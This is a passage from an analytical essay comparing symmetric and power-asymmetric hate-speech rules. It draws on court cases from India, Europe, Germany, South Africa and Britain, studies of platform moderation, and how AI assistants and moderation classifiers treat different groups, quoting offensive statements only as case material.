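A company could also have experts decide which groups hold power and give its moderators the resulting list. India has used an official list for decades. Its Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989 punishes anyone outside the listed castes and tribes who insults a member of a listed group in public view in order to humiliate them. The law is openly power-asymmetric, because a Dalit who humiliates a Brahmin does not commit the offense.

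India's lists show that a government can name the groups it considers oppressed and enforce a speech rule based on those lists. But the lists of castes differ from state to state, and the order that governs them admits only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists. A Dalit who converts to Christianity can lose the legal status even if his neighbors still treat him as an untouchable. India also built its lists over many years, largely to allocate university places, government jobs and seats in parliament. In most countries, a company would have to create such lists from nothing, and it would need them for race and religion as well as caste.

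Reddit used none of these methods and relied on one undefined word, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a company could succeed with more preparation.

### The European Court of Human Rights and vulnerability

Courts can spend far more time on such questions than moderators can. In 2007 Savva Terentyev, a blogger in northern Russia, commented on a police search of a local newspaper's office. He called police officers thugs and wrote that every Russian city should have an oven, like those at Auschwitz, for burning "infidel cops". A Russian court convicted him of inciting hatred against the police as a "social group" and gave him a one-year suspended prison sentence.

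In *Savva Terentyev v. Russia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found that Terentyev's conviction violated his freedom of expression. It reasoned that the police could hardly count as an unprotected minority, a historically oppressed group, or a group facing deep-rooted prejudice, and so did not need the heightened protection from insults that such a group might need. According to Mizerski's *Glosa do wyroku Europejskiego Trybunału Praw Człowieka z 28 sierpnia 2018 r*, a Polish commentary, the Court had never before discussed at length who should benefit from hate-speech law.

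In a 2009 guide to hate-crime laws, the human-rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe warned against vague terms such as "social group". According to a passage of the guide reproduced by Lexploria, a legal database, the term might cover police officers or politicians, whom few people regard as oppressed.

The Court also ruled as it did because it read the oven as a crude metaphor for ridding the police of corrupt officers, and because it thought the police should tolerate more abuse than other people unless the words were likely to provoke imminent violence against them. So its ruling does not mean that anyone may call for the murder of a powerful group.

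The case also concerned an occupation, which most symmetric policies do not protect. The Court did not decide whether men or white people should have less protection than women or Black people.

In February 2021 the European Court of Human Rights treated a group's vulnerability as a reason to extend protection. Roma and Jewish Bulgarians had sued Volen Siderov, the leader of a nationalist party, over his statements about their groups, and Bulgarian courts had given them no redress. The Court had to decide whether an attack on a whole group could affect its members badly enough to interfere with their private lives.

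The Court's answer depends on factors including the group's size, homogeneity, social position, and vulnerability or history of stigmatization, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Minority Vilification*. The Court also considers what the speaker said, how much influence the speaker had, and the political climate. In *Budinova and Chaprazov v. Bulgaria*, it started from the disadvantaged position of Roma in Bulgaria and then looked at how the other factors reinforced it (Várnagy, 2021).

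The Jewish applicants in *Behar and Gutman v. Bulgaria* (2021) also won. The Court asked only whether the statements about each group were serious enough. It did not have to decide whether Jews or Roma had more power, which would have been much harder.

The Court still uses this approach. In *Budinova and Isaev v. Bulgaria* (2026), two Roma journalists complained about speeches that Valeri Simeonov, another nationalist leader, had made in parliament. In December 2014 he said that part of the "Gypsy ethnic group" had turned into "brazen, arrogant and brutalised humanoids". His defence was that he meant only those who broke the law. Facebook's reviewers might have accepted this in 2017, when the company did not protect subsets of groups. A Bulgarian district court rejected this defence because any Roma person could have felt affected, but higher courts overturned its ruling.

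Simeonov also presented his own side as the victim. In a second speech he asked why his opponents did not lecture against "xenophobia and racism against Bulgarians", who are the large majority of the country's people. If a speaker's own account of who held power had been decisive, his speech would have counted as an attack on a more powerful group. The European Court found that Bulgaria had discriminated by failing to give the two journalists redress, and it took into account both the position of Roma and Simeonov's status. It reached the same result in *Asen Asenov v. Bulgaria* (2026), a second case about a party leader's statements on Roma.

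These judgments make weighting look feasible, but the European Court ruled more than eleven years after Simeonov's first speech. The judges also knew how much power he had, because he was a prominent politician. A moderator who sees an anonymous post has neither that much time nor that knowledge of the speaker. A company could still follow the Court in treating a group's vulnerability as one of several reasons to take an attack more seriously.

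### German decisions on insults to Germans

Section 130 of Germany's penal code, the country's main hate-speech offense, protects any "part of the population". This wording doesn't mention power, but it raises the question of whether the majority counts as such a part.

In 2016 Malik Karabulut, a former board member of a Turkish parents' association in Hamburg, called Germans a "race of mutts" on Facebook. He was angry that the German parliament had recognized the Ottoman killing of Armenians as genocide. Hamburg's prosecutors closed the case in 2017 without charging him. They reasoned that Germans as a whole were not a distinguishable part of the population, and that the group was too large for the remark to count as a personal insult to each member.

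The first reason is doubtful because millions of people who live in Germany are not German, so Germans are a part of the population in the ordinary sense. Prosecutors made this decision, and a court might have disagreed. The decision caused enough anger that the far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed in 2018 to extend section 130 to insults against Germans. This slightly supports the warning, common among supporters of symmetry, that excluding a majority gives its politicians a grievance to use.

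A later case shows that large groups can be protected. A man had written on his website that women were inferior, second-class human beings who were closer to animals. A regional court in Bonn acquitted him because it thought section 130 did not cover attacks on women in general. In 2020 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne overturned the acquittal, holding that women are a part of the population even though they make up about half of it. By the same reasoning, men are also a part of the population, so the ruling does not favor the less powerful sex.

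German judges give weight to history in one setting, when they decide whether members of a group can sue over an insult to it. In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice heard a claim against a man who had displayed leaflets calling the murder of millions of Jews a Zionist swindle. The plaintiff was born after the war, but his Jewish grandfather had died at Auschwitz. The court let him sue, reasoning that the persecution had marked every Jew in Germany, so anyone who denied it attacked each of them personally. Members of most groups that large have no such claim. In a 1995 case about the slogan "soldiers are murderers", the Federal Constitutional Court explained that the larger the group an insult targets, the less it usually affects each member.

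German law thus treats Germans, women and Jews differently without ranking them by power. The judges in the 1979 case relied on a specific historical fact and its connection to the defendant's words, so they did not have to estimate how much influence Jews had in West Germany. Meta's ban on Holocaust denial works similarly.

### South African decisions on white people

South Africa is a harder case because white people there are a small minority who used to rule the country and are still much richer on average than the Black majority. The Equality Act of 2000 forbids hate speech on grounds that include race but doesn't say which races it protects, so courts had to decide whether the country's history should limit white people's protection.

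In January 2016 Velaphi Khumalo, a provincial government employee, wrote on Facebook that he wanted to cleanse South Africa of white people and that Black people should do to them what Hitler did to the Jews. He was reacting to a post by Penny Sparrow, a white estate agent who had compared Black people on a beach to monkeys. An equality court found Sparrow's post to be hate speech.

In 2018 Judge Roland Sutherland of the High Court in Johannesburg ruled that Khumalo had committed hate speech too. He thought treating white people, or any other race, as outsiders was contrary to the constitution. He also thought some Black readers might adopt Khumalo's attitude and some white readers might reply in kind, and that both reactions would set back the effort to build a less divided society. This argument for reciprocity doesn't depend on whether white people are vulnerable.

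The threat in Khumalo's post was severe enough that most power-asymmetric policies would also forbid it. A struggle-era song with the words "shoot the Boer" has divided judges more. "Boer" literally means "farmer" and often refers to Afrikaners, white South Africans of mainly Dutch descent. Julius Malema, then the leader of the youth wing of the governing African National Congress, often sang it at rallies. In 2011 Judge Colin Lamont ruled that this was hate speech. He described minorities as groups that depend on the courts because they lack political power. He therefore treated Afrikaners as a vulnerable group, although they had dominated the apartheid government less than twenty years before.

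Malema later founded his own party and kept singing the song. AfriForum, an organization that campaigns for Afrikaners, sued again and lost in 2022. The Supreme Court of Appeal dismissed its appeal in 2024. The court reasoned that a well-informed listener would understand the song as a provocative way of promoting the party's politics, including its demands for land, not as a call to kill farmers. In March 2025, the Constitutional Court refused to hear a further appeal.

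Between the two cases, the Constitutional Court narrowed the Equality Act in *Qwelane* (2021), so that hurtful words alone were no longer enough to count as hate speech. The later judges also used history differently from Lamont. They used the song's role in the fight against apartheid to work out what Malema meant by it, and did not ask whether white people were powerful enough to go without protection.

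This approach doesn't excuse everything a member of a formerly oppressed group says. In August 2025 an equality court in Cape Town found Malema guilty of hate speech over a 2022 speech in which he told supporters never to be afraid to kill. He was talking about a white man who had assaulted one of them. The court accepted that people may denounce a racist but said they may not call for his death.

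South African judges have thus kept one rule for all races, although the country's history would have given them a clear basis for ranking groups by power. Their decisions still let people say hostile things about white people if the context supports a milder reading. A platform would find it harder to judge context this way, because the judges heard expert evidence about what the song meant, while a moderator in another country may never have heard of it.

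### Brown's "Who?" question

Brown asks how a lawmaker should choose the characteristics that a ban on inciting hatred protects. He calls this the "Who?" question and sets out five approaches to it. The consistency approach compares a proposed protection with existing ones, so that similar groups get similar treatment. The practical approach considers whether people are inciting hatred against a group and whether a law could do anything about it. The formal approach looks at the characteristic, for instance whether people can change it. The functional approach starts from the purpose of the law. The democratic approach starts from voters' decisions and the rights that limit them.

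The functional approach leads most directly to asymmetry. If the purpose of a law is to prevent violence and discrimination, and incitement against Muslims leads to more of both than incitement against Christians, the law should protect Muslims in particular instead of religion in general. Brown accepts this logic and notes that some laws already name particular groups. In New South Wales, for example, the law he cites protected people from vilification for being homosexual, but not for being heterosexual.

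He then lists the problems with going further. Lawmakers would have to gather evidence on how all the groups compare, which could take years and leave all of them unprotected in the meantime. The facts would also change, so parliament would have to keep adding and repealing offenses, and the public might not know what the law forbade. Someone would have to write workable definitions of each group. Groups left out would complain of unequal treatment, and their resentment could lead to more hate speech against the groups on the list.

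None of these difficulties makes the task impossible, and some are smaller for a company than for a parliament. A company can revise its list without a vote. It also has data that no legislature has on which groups users attack and which posts they report. Facebook's researchers used such data in 2019 to choose five groups for stronger protection.

Other difficulties are greater for a company than for a parliament. A parliament judges the groups in one country, while a global platform operates in well over a hundred. If the platform assessed 20 groups in each of 150 countries, it would have 3,000 judgments to make, defend and keep up to date. Getting them right in countries where the company employs few people, and resisting governments that wanted their own supporters classed as victims, would be harder than applying them quickly, since software could show a moderator the right entry. Users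 also cannot remove executives who draw up a bad list, as voters can remove legislators.

Brown's principle of parity requires lawmakers to treat like groups alike and unlike groups differently. Applying it depends on whether a dominant group and a marginalized one are alike in the relevant way, which the two sides dispute, so the principle does not decide between the two kinds of policy.

He thinks lawmakers should reach a reasonable compromise among the five approaches that suits the country and the type of law, and he does not put the approaches in a fixed order. His tentative list of core characteristics includes race, religion, sexual orientation, gender and disability, but does not single out any particular race or religion. He treats age, occupation, political belief and a dozen others as borderline cases.

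A company that wanted to weight protection by power could limit the research required by doing so only where it is fairly clear which group holds power. Few people dispute that gay people have faced more hostility than straight people in almost every country, so a policy could name them without much research or a separate list for each country. Race is manageable within one country whose history is well documented, but much harder across countries. Religion is harder still, because a persecuted minority in one country often has the same religion as the government of another.

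## Whose speech is removed under each kind of rule?

A symmetric rule lets a company avoid ranking groups, but its critics say it silences the people it should protect. Their posts can be removed because the rule itself forbids them, because moderators misapply it, or because hostile users report the posts. A power-asymmetric rule would be a good remedy for only some of these removals.

### British prosecutions of Black Power speakers

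Section 6 of Britain's Race Relations Act 1965 made it a crime to intentionally stir up racial hatred with threatening, abusive or insulting words. It protected white people as well as Black people. The Attorney-General told Parliament in October 1967 that he would act against an offender "whatever his colour, status or description" (Hansard, 1967).

Opponents of hate-speech laws often cite the prosecutions that followed. Nadine Strossen's *Written testimony* (2017) to the United States Congress includes an article she wrote in 1990, shortly before she became president of the American Civil Liberties Union. In it she said that Black Power leaders were among the first people prosecuted, and that the authorities regularly used the law against Black people, trade unionists and anti-nuclear activists.

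The official figures partly support her. Hansard's *Race Relations Act Convictions* (1968) lists eight people convicted under section 6 by the end of 1967. The first three, including the neo-Nazi leader Colin Jordan, came from England. The other five were Michael Abdul Malik, a Black Power leader from Trinidad, and four people convicted together two weeks later, most of them from the Caribbean or Africa. Prosecutors accused all five of inciting hatred of white people, according to *1974* (2019), an article on the activist history site libcom. Five out of eight is a high share for a small part of the British population.

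Strossen's word "regularly" is too strong, because prosecutors seldom used section 6. By late 1975 they had charged only 19 people under it, according to Hansard's *Race Relations Act 1965*. Of these, 12 were convicted, one of whom won an appeal. Most of the prosecutions seem to have begun in the year before October 1967, so the pattern comes largely from one short period.

Bindman recalls in *From race to religion* that anti-racists criticized the early law because it was used more often against minorities than against people who vilified them. That is true of the convictions up to 1967 but less clearly true of the trials. In 1968 a court acquitted four members of the Racial Preservation Society, who had distributed a paper attacking immigration and "racial mixing". By then prosecutors had tried at least seven people presumably hostile to minorities (these four and the three English defendants)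 and at least five accused of hostility to white people.

The acquittals may have done more than the prosecutions to make the law lopsided. Bindman thinks the four were acquitted because they expressed their racism in moderate language. A rule against abusive words catches an angry speaker more easily than a polite one, and people protesting against mistreatment are often angry. *Legislating against hatred* (2014), a history of section 6, argues that the government was concerned with political violence as well as protecting Black and Asian Britons, and knowingly let racist agitation continue in milder words.

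Under a law that protected only minorities, Malik and the other four would not have been charged with inciting racial hatred, and the Racial Preservation Society would still not have been convicted. Such a law might also have made little difference to the most extreme speeches. In 1967, one member of Parliament complained of a speaker who had advised Black people to shoot white people, which most power-asymmetric policies would also forbid.

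Officials can also favor the powerful even when a law's wording is neutral. Strossen cites research on Germany's criminal code of 1871, which punished offenses against personal honor. The country's highest court refused to apply it to insults against Jews as a group, but applied it to insults against large landowners, Christian clergy and army officers.

### Complaints at the University of Michigan

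In May 1988, the University of Michigan introduced a symmetric conduct code that forbade students to stigmatize or victimize anyone on the basis of race, sex, religion, sexual orientation and several other traits. A psychology student sued because he feared punishment for discussing theories about biological differences between races and between sexes. In *Doe v. University of Michigan*, Cohn (1989) struck down the parts of the code that restricted speech, because they were vague and covered constitutionally protected speech.

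Strossen reports that in the single year the code was in force, white people accused Black people of racist speech in more than twenty cases. She took the figure from another writer and doesn't give the total number of complaints, so we can't tell what share of the accusations Black students faced.

Even a modest number of complaints could have been a heavy burden for Black students, because they were a minority. Suppose a campus has ten white students for every Black student, and in every pair of students of different races, each is equally likely to report the other for offensive speech. The two groups would then file the same number of complaints, but each Black student would be ten times as likely as each white student to face one. A symmetric rule can therefore burden members of a small group more, even if everyone applies it fairly.

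Strossen also claims that the university punished racist speech only twice, both times for speech by or on behalf of Black students. Her footnotes also mention an Asian American student punished for an anti-Black comment, which casts doubt on that count.

In one of the two cases, a Black student used the term "white trash" in a conversation with a white student. In the other, a dental student said he had heard from his roommate, a Black former dental student, that minorities were not treated fairly in a difficult course. The professor, who was also Black and thought the remark hurt her chances of tenure, filed a complaint. The student agreed to write a letter of apology.

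The only student to have a full disciplinary hearing was a Black student of social work, accused of sexist and homophobic speech. The panel found him guilty of sexual harassment, but cleared him of the charge that he had harassed gay students when he said homosexuality was an illness he could treat. He believed the university had singled him out for his race and his politics.

Charles Lawrence had foreseen that codes like Michigan's might be used against Black students. He proposed exempting insults aimed at people because they belonged to a dominant majority group. At Duke University in January 1990, according to Strossen, he explained that his rule would forbid a white woman to disparage a Black man or a gay man but would allow her to disparage a white heterosexual man. Strossen asked whether Black students would count as the dominant group at Howard, a historically Black university.

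Lawrence's rule would have protected the student who said "white trash". It would not have helped the social work student, because it would still have protected women and gay people from his speech. The dental student instead needed a clear statement that students may report unfair treatment without first proving it. Strossen does not describe the twenty or more complaints, so it is unclear whether Lawrence's rule would have prevented most of them or only a few.

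### Facebook's decisions on reported posts

Platforms make far more decisions than courts or universities, but outsiders can seldom see them. In 2017 ProPublica collected more than 900 posts from its readers and asked Facebook to explain 49 decisions that readers thought were wrong. Facebook admitted 22 mistakes and defended 19 decisions. In six cases it said the posts broke its rules but its reviewers had never judged them, and in two it lacked the information to answer.

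Readers picked out decisions that annoyed them, so these numbers do not give an error rate. Most complaints were about hate speech that Facebook had left up, and only a few were about legitimate posts it had deleted. The test is therefore better evidence that Facebook failed to protect people from hate speech than that it deleted legitimate posts.

Some of the examples do show that a literal rule can work against the people it should protect. Facebook kept a picture mocking a Black man with a fried-chicken bucket on his head and a caption about food stamps, explaining that it contained no specific attack on a protected group. It deleted a woman's exasperated comment about racial inequality, "White people are the fucking most." As with the Racial Preservation Society, a literal rule allowed an indirect insult while a blunt complaint was removed. A company could correct this by banning more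 kinds of mockery, without changing which groups it protects.

Facebook banned the feminist activist Annie Ramsey from posting for 30 days after she shared a picture of a sleeping woman with other users' comments calling for rape. Her caption said that women don't write such things. Facebook restored the post when ProPublica asked about it, because the caption condemned sexual violence. The rules therefore already allowed the post, and the reviewer had misapplied them. Facebook also deleted the statement "Men really are trash" by a member of Ramsey's group, but it defended that deletion, which the rule itself required.

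Several of the women whom Nurik interviewed in early 2018 saw "men are scum" as punching up and thought Facebook should consider the difference in power between men and women. Others complained that Facebook's reviewers were inconsistent because they removed the original "men are scum" post but left up the sexist comments that provoked it. Another interviewee said Facebook deleted posts that warned women about one predatory man.

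Some of Nurik's interviewees were researchers or activists rather than banned users, and she had no comparison group of men who had insulted women. Her interviews are good evidence of how the bans felt and of the reasons women gave for their posts, but they can't show that Facebook punished women more often than men for the same kind of post.

Facebook's civil rights auditors also found that reviewers sometimes removed posts that condemned hate speech. After the auditors' 2019 report, Facebook tried having some of its American reviewers handle only hate speech, hoping they would get better at judging context. The audit ended in 2020 without figures on which groups these mistakes affected most. The finding that about 90 percent of certain removals concerned white people and men doesn't show this either, because it describes the targets of the deleted posts, not the people who wrote them.

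### Removals reported by Black, transgender and conservative users

The best comparison between groups of users comes from Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users*. They asked 909 Americans whether a site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. They deliberately recruited many transgender people and members of racial minorities, and later added more conservatives.

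Transgender participants were more likely than cisgender participants (people whose gender matches their sex at birth) to have lost content (46 percent versus 26) or a whole account (19 percent versus 10). Conservatives were also more likely than moderates to have lost content (34 percent versus 25) or an account (21 percent versus 10). Black participants were more likely than white participants to have lost an account (16 percent versus 10), but the difference in lost content was not statistically significant.

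Some later writing overstates the certainty of these results. DSA Observatory's *Disparate Content Moderation* (2023), a report on European civil society groups, refers to "clear evidence" that excessive removal hurts Black people and sex workers disproportionately, and cites Haimson and colleagues among its sources. But the survey relied on participants' memories and counted only removals they disagreed with. A group that objects to more of its removals will therefore report more of them, even if sites delete its posts no more often than other groups' posts.

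In a second survey, 207 Black, transgender or conservative people who had lost content or an account reported what had been removed. A different hate-speech rule could have prevented only some of these removals. Of the 66 transgender participants, 14 had lost posts that a site wrongly treated as adult content, in some cases because the posts were about gender-affirming surgery, and ten had lost posts that insulted or criticized a dominant group, such as men or white people. Of the 100 Black participants, 11 had lost posts about racism or racial justice and seven had lost criticism of a dominant group.

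A power-asymmetric rule would mainly spare criticism of dominant groups from removal. Such criticism was a real part of what these users lost, but not the largest part for either group. Later research has continued to find problems outside hate-speech rules. Hindi (2024), in *Study*, describes research by Haimson's group on comments that transgender users sent to the Oversight Board after Instagram removed pictures of two people without shirts. In January 2025, Meta blamed a technical error for removing Facebook posts by LGBTQIA+ groups, according to an ABC News story cited in Jiang's *Caught in the Filter*.

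The removals from conservatives are harder to judge. Haimson and colleagues thought that most of these removals were consistent with the sites' rules, since the deleted posts were often false claims about Covid-19, pornography or hate speech. One man whose post said he hated LGBT people objected to its removal because the post was "just truth". The researchers coded the answers themselves, disclosed that they were all politically liberal, and chose to center the concerns of oppressed people. Conservative researchers might have put more of the disputed posts in a gray area. But if conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while Black and transgender users mostly lost posts that did not, equal removal rates would not show that the sites treated these groups equally.

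### Posts that describe racism

People who write about discrimination often have to repeat the words used against them. Nurik cites a 2017 Washington Post story in which a white man called a woman's children a racial slur and Facebook stopped her from sharing what he had said. She needed a reviewer who could tell that she was quoting him, and a rule that left white people unprotected would not have helped her, because the slur in her post was against Black people.

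Lee and colleagues (2024), in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, compared posts on a neighborhood-based social network in which people described being targets of racism with other posts on the network. Five widely used moderation algorithms, some built on large language models, disproportionately flagged the descriptions of racism as toxic. Users also disproportionately flagged them for removal.

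This is stronger evidence than the surveys, because the researchers had the text itself and did not depend on what users remembered or resented. It also suggests that the choice between symmetric and power-asymmetric rules does not explain the result. A description of racism does not attack white people, so neither kind of rule forbids it. The software was designed to detect toxic language, a broader category than hate speech, and many of the users may have sincerely found the posts too unpleasant for a neighborhood site.

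In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw such a post suppressed came to view the community and their place in it more negatively. A wrongful removal can therefore affect many people besides the author. Lee and colleagues also found that rewording the guidelines people consulted when deciding what to flag reduced how often people across the political spectrum flagged such posts. This result is especially useful to a company that wants to keep a symmetric rule, because the new wording did not have to declare any group less deserving of protection.

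An exception for describing discrimination works only if moderators or software can recognize such descriptions. Rho and colleagues (2024) collected social media posts that either committed racial microaggressions (everyday slights) or recalled suffering them. They checked their labels with Black participants and used language-processing software to tell the two kinds of post apart by their wording. The exception requires the same distinction, though microaggressions are often subtler than the slurs and insults that hate-speech rules cover.

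The exception should also cover people who describe someone else's experience. *I'm so sick and tired of this* (Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles, 2025) examines the different roles of people who disclose racism on social media. A parent, friend or bystander may have as good a reason to tell the story as the target does. The Michigan dental student, for example, was repeating what his roommate had told him.

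### What each remedy would change

The table sorts the main examples by what caused the removal or punishment. Its entries are based on a power-asymmetric rule that doesn't protect white people and men from insults, and a symmetric rule with a broad exception for speech that describes or condemns discrimination.

| Speech | Main cause | Power-asymmetric rule | Symmetric rule with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
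| "Men really are trash" | The rule | Allows it | Allows it only if the context is discrimination |
| "White trash", said to a white student | The rule | Probably allows it | Forbids it |
| A student's report that minorities were treated unfairly | A vague rule | Does not clearly help | Allows it |
| Comments calling for rape, reposted to condemn them | A mistake | Does not help | Allows it, if the reviewer reads the caption |
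| A mother's account of a slur against her children | Probably a mistake | Does not help | Allows it, if the reviewer sees that she is quoting |
| A Black student's homophobic remarks | The rule | Forbids them | Forbids them |
| A picture of gender-affirming surgery | A mistake about nudity | Does not help | Does not help |

The exception would protect more of these examples than the asymmetric rule would, but it would not protect people who insult a dominant group without describing anything in particular. Didi Delgado's post that all white people are racist is a borderline case, because it both generalizes about a race and makes a claim about discrimination.

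Ramsey's ban shows the risk of relying on exceptions. Facebook's rules already protected her, but she got her post back only because a journalist asked about it. An exception needs reviewers who have time to read the whole post and an appeals process for users when reviewers don't read it all. Facebook had no formal appeals process in 2017. A power-asymmetric rule would be simpler to apply to "men are trash", since a reviewer who knows that men are unprotected needs no context.

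Leaving white people off the list of protected groups may also prevent some mistaken removals. Software that misreads a complaint about racism as an attack on white people would not delete it on that ground. But the software may still delete the complaint because it contains a slur against Black people.

Malicious reporting is the cause with the least evidence. Only three of the 207 people in Haimson and colleagues' second survey said that a group of people or bots had mass-reported their posts. That could be an underestimate, because users seldom learn who reported them. People who aren't trying to silence minorities also mass-report posts. Members of Ramsey's group repeatedly reported a picture of a bloodied woman in a shopping cart, with a caption about returning a defective sandwich-maker, until Facebook removed it. Facebook said it recognized duplicate reports and limited how often it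 reviewed a single post.

A false report does damage only when a moderator or a program upholds it, so changing which groups a rule protects defends against false reports only indirectly. The change would make some posts about white people and men less likely to be removed, but enemies of a transgender user could still report her photographs as nudity. Better checks on reports would protect both kinds of posts. These checks matter more now that Meta relies mainly on users' reports to find hateful posts, particularly if ordinary users are as quick to flag posts describing racism as Lee and colleagues found.

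### Abuse and departures under an asymmetric rule

Leaving a group unprotected also has drawbacks. Users may take the lack of protection as permission to abuse any member of the group, and a man who finds "men are trash" under every photograph he posts may decide to leave the platform. A rule against harassment could cover the most targeted abuse, but not a stream of general insults that no one had addressed to him, and a moderator who sees the comments one at a time may not notice that he is the target.

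The worry also applies to minorities whom others see as oppressors. In 1974 Britain's National Union of Students resolved to keep "openly racist and fascist organizations" from speaking on campuses, partly to stop a rise in antisemitism. According to Strossen, students who regarded Zionism as racism used the resolution the next year to disrupt speeches by Israelis and Zionists, including the Israeli ambassador. The union repealed the resolution in 1977. It depended on a judgment about who was oppressing whom, similar to the one a power-asymmetric hate-speech rule requires, though it was not such a rule itself.

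There is little direct evidence on whether a power-asymmetric rule drives users away. Reddit dropped its majority clause after about two days, too soon to learn much. When Facebook stopped automatically deleting contempt for white people, men and Americans in 2020, it kept the change quiet, so few users could have reacted to it as a policy. The accounts of the change include no figures on whether members of those groups received more abuse or used the site less.

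Haimson and colleagues describe a partial parallel in conservatives who objected to moderation on the large platforms and tried moving to Parler and later Gettr, which promised lighter rules. Many soon lost interest because the sites filled with abuse and false information. People sometimes leave, or try to, when they think a platform treats their side unfairly. But these users resented the removal of their own posts, which is different from feeling unprotected against other people's posts. Their disappointment with the new sites suggests that weak protection can also drive users away, though protection on those sites was weak for everyone.

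Badly enforced symmetric rules also leave some people feeling unprotected. Two of Nurik's interviewees said they did not feel safe on Facebook, even though its written rule covered women fully. She cites a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which women were twice as likely as men to say they had been harassed online because of their gender. If men and women are equally likely to leave when harassed, a company that fails to protect women will lose more users than one that fails to protect men.

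Researchers could test the opposite worry with a version of Lee and colleagues' follow-up experiment. They could show some men a platform that leaves up "men are trash" but removes "women are trash", and other men a platform that leaves up both. Comparing the two groups' willingness to stay would separate the effect of the insult from that of the unequal rule.

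## How AI assistants and moderation models treat attacks on different groups

Companies now use large language models as moderation models, which score users' posts for hate, and as assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text. Both uses raise the question of whether to protect all groups equally or give more protection to groups with less power. For example, a developer has to decide whether an assistant should write an insulting joke about men and whether it should write the same joke about women.

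An assistant's refusal to write a joke is milder than a deletion in one respect, because it removes nothing the user has said, and the user can still write the joke without help. But one model answers many millions of people, so a slight imbalance in its refusals is repeated far more often than any single moderator's could be.

### The written rules of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, states that the assistant "must not generate hateful content targeting protected groups". The rule covers slurs, insults and any demeaning language, and gives race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability as examples of protected characteristics.

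OpenAI's examples suggest that "protected groups" covers more than vulnerable groups. In one, a user asks for a list of reasons to put Christians in camps, and the assistant should decline. In another, a user asks for a roommate advertisement that says "No white people", and the assistant should write it without the exclusion. If the user wants to exclude parents instead, the assistant should include that exclusion, because OpenAI does not treat parenthood as a protected trait.

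This text dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists changes concerning teenagers, false premises and other matters, plus "a few other small changes". It doesn't mention the rule on hate, so that rule is probably much the same.

Neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch off the rule on hate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a user can override a separate rule against abuse by asking for abuse. A short, balding computer science professor who asks for a roast should therefore get jokes about his height and hair. He presumably could not get insults about his race, even if he wanted them, because the rule on hate makes no exception for users in the targeted group.

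Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes the instructions, called system prompts, that it places before every conversation on its website and apps. According to *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, Claude should be "wary" of jokes and creative writing that rely on stereotypes, "including of majority groups". Anthropic used the same sentence in a prompt dated 9 November 2026.

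Anthropic has kept its mention of majorities for more than two years but has softened the wording. Willison (2024) copied the March 2024 version, which read "Claude doesn't engage in stereotyping, including the negative stereotyping of majority groups." The newer sentence says only that the model is "wary", so it may still write a joke based on stereotypes. Anthropic's prompt of 30 October 2026 for Claude Opus 5 also instructed the model to decline only when helping would create a specific risk of serious harm, and said that "merely edgy" requests do not meet that standard.

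The mention of majority groups suggests that Anthropic expected its models to be less cautious about stereotypes of men or white people than about stereotypes of other groups, and wanted to correct this. The published prompt is only part of what shapes Claude's answers. Willison has pointed out that Anthropic adds instructions for features such as memory and web search that it does not publish with the core prompt. Training also has much more influence than any prompt on what a model does.

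### How a symmetric text can produce unequal results

A moderator can read a rule and try to apply it to a group nobody has mentioned before. A classifier learns mainly from examples, so how it treats a group depends on which attacks on that group its developers collected and how people labeled them.

Researchers built many of the early collections of labeled posts around minorities. In 2016 Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published about 16,000 tweets labeled as racist, sexist or neither. They based their criteria on critical race theory, the school of legal thought to which Matsuda and Lawrence belong. Several of the criteria applied only to a "minority", such as attacking one or negatively stereotyping one. Software trained on such labels could learn a power-asymmetric rule even if the company using it had written a symmetric one.

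Tests can have the same gap. HateCheck, a widely used set of test sentences from 2021, covers women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. A classifier could pass every test and still fail to flag "men are trash". ToxiGen, from 2022, has about 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. Half are harmless, because the dataset was also meant to stop software from flagging sentences merely for mentioning a minority. The focus on these groups was reasonable, since they suffer most from both missed hate speech and mistaken flags, but developers who rely on these tests alone will not notice how their software handles insults to majorities.

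A classifier can also treat groups differently because some are attacked more often in its training data, even if every label is fair and no rule distinguishes between the groups. Suppose 40 percent of the training comments that mention Jews are hateful, but only 5 percent of those that mention men, and that the word "stupid" is ten times as common in hateful comments as in others. If the classifier combines these two clues, the word "stupid" multiplies the odds that a comment is hateful by ten. For comments that mention Jews, the odds rise from 2:3 to 20:3, a probability of 87 percent. For those that mention men, they rise from 1:19 to 10:19, or 34 percent. If the classifier flags anything above 40 percent, it will flag "Jews are stupid" and pass "men are stupid".

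Frequency can also have the opposite effect. Facebook's software removed many insults to white people and men, partly because users posted them often and in similar words. The direction of the bias depends on which texts the developers collected.

Developers sometimes try to correct such biases with artificial examples. UnHerd (2022) quoted a passage from OpenAI's paper on its moderation tool that describes templates such as "[subject] is selfish/foolish/narrow-minded." OpenAI's researchers filled the blank with either a demographic group or a random object, presumably to teach the tool that the sentence is hateful only when it is about people. This method works best for the groups the researchers included.

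Moderation models learn people's judgments from the labels in their training data. *xList-Hate* (2026), a paper on detecting hate speech, summarizes research in which human raters' decisions varied with their background and group membership, while language models' biases followed their training data and the goals they were trained toward. Henry and colleagues found that most people rate an insult as more offensive when its target has low status. A model trained to predict such ratings accurately will therefore rate insults as more offensive when they target low-status groups.

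### OpenAI's moderation tool in January 2023

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, published an early large test of this kind through the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) tested the tool that OpenAI used to check users' messages to ChatGPT and its replies. Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences, and ran the full set once for each group.

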